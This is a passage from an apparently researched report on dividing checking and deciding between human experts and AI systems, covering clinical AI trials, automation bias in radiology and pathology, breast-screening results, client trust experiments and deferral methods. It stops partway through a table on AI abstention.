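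*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE in a real clinic. In Boston, 100 patients chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed to be at risk. No doctor had to stop a chat, but they spoke up on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

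The patients' own clinicians then received the chat and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they hadn't had a chance to read either before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for only 61% of patients, so the true share could be quite different. Still, a planned review can easily be missed in a busy clinic. The live supervisors were more dependable, but supervising every chat takes up time that the AI is meant to save doctors.

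The Boston study had no control group. It doesn't show whether AMIE improved care or how many of its errors a clinician would have caught under normal conditions. Google is running a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care with the American healthcare provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### Why checking a draft differs from judging afresh

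If an AI invents a symptom, a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the note with the patient's chat. It is harder to notice that the AI forgot to ask about a symptom, because the chat has nothing to compare the note with. The reviewer has to work out what a good doctor would have asked, which means thinking through the case almost from the beginning.

Such gaps were common in the AMIE experiment. The scenarios listed ten warning signs that a doctor might ask about. AMIE covered 64% of them on average, while the two human groups covered 40% and 52%. Good doctors don't need to ask every question, but a reviewer who has only the chat cannot know how the patient would have answered the questions that weren't asked. An AI checker has the same limitation. Of 12 patient-safety reports during Penda's 2025 study, three involved visits where the AI couldn't have helped because the record lacked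 the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

A draft also influences where the reviewer looks. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey explained that people give less of their limited attention to whatever a machine seems to have covered. For example, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect computer prompts led readers of medical images to miss cancers they had found without help.

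Researchers can measure this bias by giving experts wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
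|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. About 70% of the 44 participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In a newsletter about the trial, Patel gives average scores of 73% for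 the group with planted errors and 85% for the other group. Only half of the cases had planted errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice this 12-point gap.

An AI's explanations may not be enough to help the reviewer spot faulty reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when visual explanations accompanied them. People also defer more to AI when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

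Planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but they exaggerate how often a good AI would give it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists made 560 assessments with an AI's help. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

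The AI in the other experiment was much more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 120 of the 5,264 displayed predictions were wrong. Pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong prediction only 12 times, or in 0.2% of all observations. For the average patient, the AI's error rate can matter more than how carefully the reviewer checks its predictions, but a patient with one of the 120 wrong predictions depends entirely on the reviewer to catch it.

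Doctors don't always copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers couldn't reliably tell the notes of specialists who had this help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although some specialists may have ignored the chatbot's work.

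### Breast screening combines both directions

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI to decide which scans need both. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score, and the clinic sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whether to call a woman back. In effect, the AI did the first pass and the radiologists checked it.

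The latest results cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a screening that didn't find them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are an important test because finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the new arrangement with standard double reading.

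| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found | Higher (p = 0.031) | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and the other two from the medical reference service epocrates. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work for the radiologists and 29% more cancers found, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

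Gommers and colleagues showed, as they set out to, that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse. Because it also nearly halves radiologists' reading work, that is already a good result for a service short of radiologists. A press release on ecancer overstated the interval-cancer result by describing it as a 12% reduction. With 105,934 women split equally, the rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

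MASAI is stronger evidence than the AMIE studies because it involved real patients and followed them long enough to reveal missed cancers. But it tested sorting and marking together, so it can't show which of them helped. If the marks cause automation bias, their benefits outweighed it here. The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so we don't know how much the radiologists added.

### Do checkers lose their skills?

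An expert who mainly checks an AI's work gets less practice at the task, which over time could weaken the skill needed to check it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern about AI in clinics and cite a study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Before their centres introduced an AI that highlights polyps, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI.

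The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The AI also worked alongside the endoscopists rather than making a first diagnosis for them to check. If skills can fade under that arrangement, they might fade faster among experts who only approve drafts, but there is little direct evidence on this.

The results from Penda suggest the opposite. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among officers without it. Officers with the tool apparently learned to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out. They made the first judgement on every patient and then got immediate feedback, which is a good way to learn. But part of the drop may have come from learning to write notes that avoided a red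 response. Nobody tested how well these officers worked after losing access to the tool.

### When is each direction stronger?

Whether the expert or the AI should do the checking depends on how well each one checks, as well as how accurate each is alone, because a person can be good at doing the work and poor at checking it, or the reverse. If both were equally good at checking, the more accurate one should do the work and the other should check it. Suppose an expert alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 90.

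| Arrangement | First answers right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks the expert | 80 | 12 | 2 | 90 |
| Expert checks the AI, whose errors are hard to see | 90 | 2 | 4 | 88 |
| Expert checks the AI, whose errors are easy to see | 90 | 6 | 1 | 95 |

In the second row, the team does worse than the AI alone. Similarly, when reviewers changed the quality of AMIE's diagnoses, they mostly lowered it. In the third row, the team has the same expert but does better than either member alone.

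The AI is therefore the better checker when experts make slips that show up in the record and have time to act on a warning. When AI Consult ran without showing its alerts to officers, it flagged an unsafe prescription for a newborn and a case of high-risk chest pain in a young adult who later died. An AI can also check every case without getting tired, and in the 2026 trial it did so for about 4 US cents per patient. Having the AI check the expert works least well when the record is incomplete or when experts have stopped paying attention to alerts.

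The expert is the better checker when the AI's errors conflict with something the expert can see or already knows. Penda's officers complained that the AI overlooked which drugs were available locally. In the Boston study, evaluators who didn't know the source rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, but the diagnoses as about equally good. A doctor who reviews an AI's plan may therefore add more by checking whether the patient can follow it than by rechecking the diagnosis.

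When the AI is more accurate than the expert and its remaining errors look plausible, asking the expert to approve every draft is likely to add little. It is a better use of the expert's time to judge the riskiest cases without seeing the AI's answer. This situation will probably become more common as models improve, because a stronger AI should make fewer errors that an expert can catch.

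## Does clients' trust in a team follow from their trust in its members?

Researchers can't yet predict how much clients will trust a team from how much they trust the expert and the AI. In the most relevant experiment, clients who saw an AI catch an expert's mistake trusted the expert less and the team slightly less, but their trust in the AI didn't increase. Other studies suggest that bringing in an AI can lower trust in an expert who has made no mistake. Because trust in each member can change when they work together, an organisation can't measure it separately and add up the results.

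### What trust questionnaires measure

Clients usually can't check the advice, so researchers ask them about the adviser. The *Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) measures three qualities with 16 pairs of opposite adjectives.

| Quality | What it means | Examples of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The expert is competent | Qualified–unqualified, experienced–inexperienced |
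| Integrity | The expert keeps to professional standards such as honesty and fairness | Honest–dishonest, sincere–insincere |
| Benevolence | The expert means well towards others | Considerate–inconsiderate, responsible–irresponsible |

Clients can judge an adviser's competence, honesty and benevolence separately. An adviser who overlooks a rule may seem less competent but just as honest, while one who pushes a product to earn a commission may seem competent but not benevolent.

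Many of the adjectives suit people better than software. It is hard to say, for example, what would make a scheduling program unselfish. To compare trust in an expert, an AI and a team, researchers need plainer statements that fit all three, such as a statement that the client can trust the information each one presents.

### When the AI catches the adviser's mistake

Kim and colleagues asked both kinds of question in their course-advising experiment. They recruited 157 adults online, and each played a student planning a timetable in a scripted chat with an adviser.

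The six versions covered three arrangements, each with and without a mistake by the adviser. The adviser worked without AI, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI monitoring the session automatically. In the versions with a mistake, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. The adviser without AI then found the mistake by checking a rule book, while in the other two arrangements the AI found it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule. The table gives each arrangement's average rating without a mistake, followed by its average with one.

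| Rating of the adviser (1 to 7) | No AI | Adviser calls the AI | AI monitors automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6.38 → 5.37 | 6.13 → 5.20 | 6.01 → 5.45 |
| Integrity | 6.08 → 5.52 | 6.23 → 5.73 | 6.00 → 5.78 |
| Benevolence | 5.77 → 5.37 | 5.94 → 5.37 | 5.77 → 5.36 |
| Willingness to return | 6.36 → 4.39 | 6.10 → 4.89 | 5.93 → 5.32 |

Mistakes lowered all four ratings, even though someone corrected every mistake. They explained 13% of the variation in ratings of expertise and 15% in willingness to return, but only 6% in integrity and 4% in benevolence. Participants seem to have seen the adviser mostly as less competent, rather than less honest or caring.

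Clients' willingness to return also varied more after a mistake, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points compared with 1.2 without one. Some clients evidently forgive an error that puts others off, but the spread may also be smaller without a mistake because ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

Participants who had seen an AI also rated the AI and the team. They did not trust the AI significantly more or less when it caught a mistake than when it approved a valid plan. They did rate the team significantly lower on two of three statements when there was a mistake. Mistakes explained 4% to 6% of the variation in those two ratings, compared with 8% to 11% for the same statements about the adviser.

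No rating differed significantly depending on whether the adviser called the AI or it ran automatically. An earlier version of the paper, with 77 participants, had suggested that advisers who call the AI might seem less expert, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

### Why did the AI get no credit?

Kim and colleagues think clients hold the human responsible even when an AI does part of the work. That is plausible, since the adviser was the one talking to the student. But the trust ratings are only indirect evidence of this, because a client who had expected the AI to work could give it full credit for the catch without trusting it more than before.

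The AI also correctly approved every valid plan and flagged every invalid one, so participants had little reason to rate it differently in the two cases. It didn't explain its corrections or indicate its confidence, so participants had even less information for judging it. Clients who had seen it miss a mistake might have lost trust in it as quickly as they did in the adviser.

Using AI may have slightly reduced the damage a mistake did to clients' willingness to return. Willingness fell by 2.0 points without AI, by 1.2 when the adviser called the AI and by 0.6 when the AI ran automatically. The gap between 2.0 and 0.6 would look convincing if it were the only comparison (p is about 0.03, calculated from the published averages), but it is one of the most striking of many, and the overall test was not significant. Nearly a third of the gap comes from the lower starting rating of advisers with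 automatic monitoring. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Kim and colleagues also calculated that the ratings of the adviser, the AI and the team were about 4 to 7 times as likely under a model with no difference between the two AI arrangements as under a model with one. That is moderate evidence that who sets the AI to work doesn't affect these ratings. The calculation left out the sessions without AI, so it can't show whether having an AI protects the adviser.

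The type of AI involvement may matter more when more is at stake. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compares academic advising with a medical setting in which the human expert is a technician. Again, errors lowered trust in the human, while trust in the AI changed comparatively little. But in the medical setting, the type of AI involvement did affect the technician's perceived expertise, general trust and clients' willingness to return.

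### Does the team's rating combine the other two?

Kim and colleagues did not test whether clients form their view of the team by averaging their views of its members, though the three ratings moved differently, which might suggest that they do. The study analysed how mistakes and the type of AI affected each rating, but not how a participant's rating of the team depended on the other two.

Group averages aren't enough to show how clients' trust in a team depends on their trust in its members. The published test results imply that a mistake lowered the adviser's ratings by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points and the team's by 0.5 to 0.7. If clients averaged their trust in the two members and their view of the AI stayed the same, the team's ratings would fall by about 0.4, which is within the margin of error. But the group average would be the same if half the clients judged the team entirely by the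 adviser and the other half entirely by the AI. In that case, greater trust in the AI would not raise the first half's trust in the team. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing the three ratings that each participant gave.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, related trust in a member to trust in the team, but they asked team members rather than clients. University students in Germany and the Netherlands designed a fitness app together by text chat. In some teams, one participant posed as an AI. Across 106 teams of three, trust in a teammate after the first task correlated at 0.42 with trust in the whole team after the second. Having an "AI" on the team made no significant difference to trust in the team. In pairs, people had slightly less confidence in an AI partner's competence and reliability (3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for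 a human).

Clients might form their views differently from the students, who worked with their teammates for up to 20 minutes at a time, depended on their information and could see what each one contributed. A client usually meets only the expert and sees only the finished advice. So a firm can't assume that clients will trust its AI because its staff do.

### A doctor, an AI or both?

René Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in German-speaking countries to imagine visiting a health centre with unexplained symptoms. Each participant read 12 scenarios, judging a doctor, a doctor supported by an AI, and a chatbot alone in each of four medical fields.

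Participants trusted the doctor most, the doctor with AI less and the chatbot least. Their willingness to share information and to follow the treatment ranked in the same order. Trust was lower in psychiatry than in cardiology, orthopaedics or dermatology, especially for the doctor with AI. Riedl and colleagues suggest that patients may expect a psychiatrist to pay them less attention when using an AI during the conversation.

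An intermediate rating looks like an average of the two members, but the label alone can produce a different order. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same written answers to medical questions. They told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI had, and the rest that the two had worked together. (In reality, ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had checked it.)

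People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI was involved. In the first of the two experiments, reliability ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations lower both for advice labeled as coming from an AI and for advice labeled as coming from a doctor with AI. Adding the doctor had no detectable advantage over the AI alone. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice with either label than advice labeled as coming from a doctor alone.

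The two studies may differ because they arranged the doctor and the AI differently. Riedl's patients met a doctor who used an AI for support, while the blend in Reis's second experiment was a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised. Clients may see the first as a doctor with a tool and the second as a machine with a supervisor. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination more if they knew that humans would make the decisions. But the configuration may not be the whole explanation, because Riedl's participants could compare all three options, while Reis's saw only one label each.

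### Trust in one member depends on the other

In a later experiment, reported in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the advertisement said | Competence | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book |
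|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.15 |

The differences were small, but doctors seemed less competent and trustworthy even when they used AI only for paperwork. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes a similar experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults. Trust was highest for doctors described as not using AI and lowest for those described as using it extensively.

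Trust can also pass from the doctor to the AI. According to the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, patients tend to trust an AI more if their own clinicians endorse it or a doctor controls it. Patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* based their trust in the AI on good experiences with health professionals and on professionals being accountable. Patients might therefore trust the same AI more when it is paired with a doctor they know than with one they don't, and a clinic couldn't learn this by asking them about the AI alone.

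Surveys have found more favourable views of combining doctors and AI. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* found nine studies that asked patients whether they preferred a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. Most patients chose a doctor using AI, including 83% of the 199 in one study of screening. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of about 12,650 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The figure was 80% among those who considered themselves AI experts and 46% among those who said they knew nothing about AI.

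These results may be consistent with the experiments. People who have to choose between a doctor, an AI and both may reason that two opinions are better than one, while people who read an advertisement may wonder why the doctor needs help. This doesn't explain why Riedl's participants, who could compare all three options, still preferred the doctor alone. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical research, trust was also highest when humans worked alone. Answers seem to depend a good deal on the subject and wording of the question, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a general survey to predict how patients will react to its own system.

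### Do clients react to the label or the writing?

An expert who passes on an AI's advice may change how it sounds as well as whose name is on it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effects of wording and source label separately. They wrote advice for eight financial decisions, such as how to repay a debt, in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. The recommendation, figures and main reasons stayed the same across the three styles. The 285 American participants each rated four pieces of advice with the correct source label, a wrong one or none.

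Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They still preferred it on eight of the ten when the advice had no label, so the preference doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the advice. Correct labels added little, but participants rated the overall quality of the AI-style text 0.47 standard deviations higher when it had an expert's label than when it had none.

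*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) is a fuller report by the same researchers on what appears to be the same experiment. It found that the planner's style mainly made the advice seem clearer and safer, while the expert label mainly made its source seem more knowledgeable. An AI label made no significant difference compared with no label. Reis and colleagues found otherwise for medical advice, perhaps because they compared an AI label with a doctor's label.

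The researchers wrote the planner's and forum versions by hand and deliberately made the AI version neutral and impersonal. A current AI could imitate the planner's style if asked. They also didn't label any advice as the joint work of a planner and an AI, so the experiment can't show how clients would rate a planner who uses AI. It suggests that a planner who copies an AI's text word for word could lose some trust even if the client never learns where the text came from, and could regain it by rewriting the text, even if the advice became no more accurate.

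### How people weigh an expert, a company's AI and their own

Besides asking people about trust in questionnaires, researchers can measure how far advice changes their minds. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants on a university course played city managers who forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. After making a forecast, participants saw a recommendation and could revise their answer. If someone forecasts 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 155, they have moved 55% of the way to the advice, so it has a weight of 0.55.

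| Supposed source of the advice | Weight in the pooled data (95% interval) | Average of each person's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| The participant's own AI assistant | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| A human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The organisation's AI has the most weight under the first method, and the human expert has the most under the second. The pooled figures depend more on cases where the advice was far from the participant's first forecast, and their intervals overlap widely. The sources also advised on different tasks in a fixed order. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that people follow a human expert more than an AI, or the reverse.

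Liu and Sinchaisri's study allows a rough test of whether people's use of two advisers follows from their use of each one alone. In its model, people weigh each source by how precise they think it is. When only one AI gave advice, the organisation's AI had a weight of 0.65, about 1.9 times that of the participant's own forecast (0.65/0.35), and the personal AI had a weight of 0.55, about 1.2 times that of the participant's forecast. If these ratios held when both gave advice, the weights would be about 0.25 for the participant's forecast, 0.45 for the organisation's AI and 0.30 for the personal AI. The actual weights were 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28.

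Participants kept more of their own forecast than the calculation predicts, but the intervals are too wide to rule the prediction out. The two advisers were both AIs, and no round showed a human expert's advice together with an AI's, so the experiment doesn't show how clients would treat a hybrid team.

Personal AI makes clients less dependent on one adviser. Hardwig's patient could get a second opinion only from another doctor, but clients can now get one from a chatbot within seconds. But this doesn't help them tell whether the adviser or the chatbot is right. Participants often went without their personal AI's advice when seeing it took even a small effort. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code, and in 25% when the code had ten characters.

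### When a better team earns less trust

Having an AI check an expert's work can make the advice more accurate but lower the client's trust, because the client sees mistakes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Suppose an adviser makes a mistake in 20 of 100 sessions. Without an AI, nobody notices, and all 100 students leave satisfied, 20 of them with an invalid schedule. If an AI monitors the sessions and catches 15 of the mistakes, only five students leave with an invalid schedule, but 15 have seen their adviser corrected. If each of those 15 is 0.6 points less willing to return, as in Kim's experiment, average willingness across all 100 students falls by about 0.1 points. The drop is small, but the less accurate arrangement would still score higher in a client survey at the end of the session. Kim and colleagues didn't include uncaught mistakes, but a student who can't check the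 rules couldn't tell such a session from one without a mistake.

Some patients also knowingly choose less accurate information. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients being prepared for surgery had to choose between a doctor and an AI that gave significantly better information but left them with no contact with a doctor. All groups preferred the doctor on average. That choice may be rational, since a doctor can offer reassurance and take responsibility, but it means that trust ratings can't be used to measure accuracy.

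Trust can affect what people do as well as how they answer questions. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress assessment by a human, but only 26% for one by a computer with the same stated accuracy. In Reis's second labelling experiment, by contrast, people were about equally likely to save a link to the service whether it offered a doctor, an AI or both (19%, 19% and 23%), though saving a link didn't commit them to following the advice.

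Clients may also resist an AI's contribution when it is most useful. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse rather than an AI, but that the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. Advice that only confirms what a client already believes adds little. If a team's AI finds that an obvious-looking treatment is wrong, the client will find the corrected advice harder to believe, even though it is better.

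Disclosing AI use can also lower clients' trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after learning that the designers had used AI. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. A team that hides its AI use might therefore earn more trust than an equally accurate team that discloses it.

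These comparisons mostly measure first impressions. A student with an invalid schedule will eventually find out, perhaps when the university refuses to let them graduate, and may then lose far more trust than one who saw the mistake corrected on the spot. Kim's participants had only one session, so the experiment can't show whether a team that visibly corrects its mistakes would earn more trust over several years.

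## How can an organisation divide checking and deciding between people and AI?

An organisation can start by testing its experts, its AI and the two together on its own past cases, and then give each kind of case to whichever of the three handled it best. The tests may show that people should see only some of the cases. In some fields, the law limits the choice by requiring that a person can overrule the AI or is responsible for the advice.

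### A procedure in seven steps

| Step | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test experts alone, the AI alone and the team on the organisation's own cases | Results from other places may not apply | Strong: results differ between experiments far more than chance would produce |
| 2. Have the expert and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's | Otherwise, one may simply repeat the other | Good for keeping a reliable record, but weak for improving accuracy by itself |
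| 3. Count the cases where only one of them is wrong | A team that chooses between two answers can gain only on these cases | Certain, because it is arithmetic |
| 4. Choose an arrangement | The same members can do better or worse in different arrangements | Moderate: mostly simulations, plus some experiments |
| 5. Name who decides | Somebody has to answer for the advice | Often a legal duty, with little evidence that it improves accuracy |
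| 6. Tell people how their cases turned out | They can learn when to believe the AI | Suggestive: it comes from comparing different studies |
| 7. Measure again when the model changes | A better model can change who should decide | Good reasoning, but so far based on calculations rather than trials |

For the first three steps, a hospital could take old scans with confirmed diagnoses and record the expert's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision for each. Campagner and colleagues note that organisations can observe all three in everyday work, while the correct answer has to come from later confirmation or a panel of experts.

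A comparison needs enough cases to show whether the expert or the AI is more accurate. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. With 200 cases, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 7 points, so the hospital couldn't be sure the AI was better. With 1,000 cases, the margin falls to about 3 points. Measuring rare but serious errors requires far larger samples, or a separate test made up of cases where such errors are likely.

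### Passing on the cases that people do better

Under *deferral*, an AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Ideally, it passes on the cases that the person is more likely than the AI to get right, which requires estimating the person's accuracy as well as its own.

Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being right about each of two contracts, a tenancy agreement and a software licence. A lawyer has a 90% chance of being right about the tenancy agreement and a 60% chance of being right about the software licence. Only the tenancy agreement should go to the lawyer, but a rule based on the AI's confidence alone would treat both contracts the same way.

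To estimate the lawyer's chances, a firm needs a record of how its lawyers have done on similar contracts, and the record becomes less useful when staff leave or improve. Finding the best way to defer is also computationally infeasible in general, according to a result by De Toni and colleagues cited by Campagner and colleagues, so practical systems have to use approximations.

Deferral gives each case to either the person or the AI, while other arrangements combine two judgements. Deferral therefore saves time, but if the AI is confidently wrong, no expert sees the case. An organisation can guard against this by having experts judge a random sample of the AI's cases without seeing its answers. If they check 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

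### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for choosing which cases to automate without testing every possible arrangement. The method applies to yes-or-no questions on which the AI gives a calibrated probability, meaning that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true.

The organisation shows people these probabilities and measures how often they then decide correctly. *V(x)* is the share of their decisions that are right when they see probability *x*. An AI deciding alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A person should decide if *V(x)* is higher than that, and otherwise the AI should.

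Agarwal and colleagues call *V* a *sufficient statistic* because the organisation needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour to choose the best arrangement. If people are overconfident or make less effort when the AI's answer seems certain, the effect already shows in how often they are right.

In a test of the method on fact-checking, American adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement was useful. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following GPT-4o.

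Agarwal and colleagues used the answers of 1,501 people to predict how well different arrangements would work, then tested five of them with 2,000 new participants. The table also shows the AI alone for comparison. Human time is averaged over all statements, including those that nobody had to judge.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
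| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything with a simplified, three-level estimate | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything with the AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
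| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best arrangement was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's estimate, and it took less than half the time. It was only 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made no significant difference, probably because an estimate close to 50% gives them very little information.

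People helped by the AI did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment described earlier instead gave the AI's information too little weight. An organisation should therefore find out which mistake its staff make before designing training.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases the organisation sends them. This wasn't quite true. People without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also a little easier for people. The predictions could be further off when an expert and an AI rely on the same evidence, such as a single X-ray. The participants were amateurs checking encyclopaedia facts, so a law firm or clinic would have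 to measure *V* for its own staff instead of copying the 33% and 69% thresholds.

### What a newer model changes

Agarwal and colleagues also used their measurements to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The estimates come from a sample of 5,000 statements, and the newer model could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
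| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

On this sample, people who decide everything with GPT-4o's help are predicted to be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, although in the actual experiment they scored one point lower (72.3% vs 73.3%). With the newer model, they would score more than 3 points lower than the AI alone. A firm that upgraded its model but kept the old arrangement would still get better advice than before, but would lose part of the improvement.

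These figures are calculated, not measured in a new experiment. They assume that people would respond to an estimate from the newer model as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o in 2024, but people who knew the newer model's record might follow it more often. The newer model may also be better than its score suggests. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. An organisation should check its own answer key in the same way before deciding where the AI needs human help.

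Repeating the measurement for a new model takes less work if the organisation has kept the experts' separate answers. It can run the model on the same cases and count the errors that the model and the experts share, without asking the experts to judge the cases again. It still needs to test the team again, because people may react differently to the new model's advice.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

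An AI can also leave every decision to people but give advice on only some cases. In theory, this removes the least useful advice, but people might resent the gaps or trust the AI less. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react when an AI withholds advice. Their 455 participants each made eight decisions about matters such as investments, credit cards and pensions.

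Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every decision. It showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, and that group knew in advance that the AI would advise only when its input was judged useful. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to participants in both groups a different option from the one they had chosen. The table shows how often they accepted the recommendation.

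| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 with the highest opinion of their financial skills | 38% | 53% |
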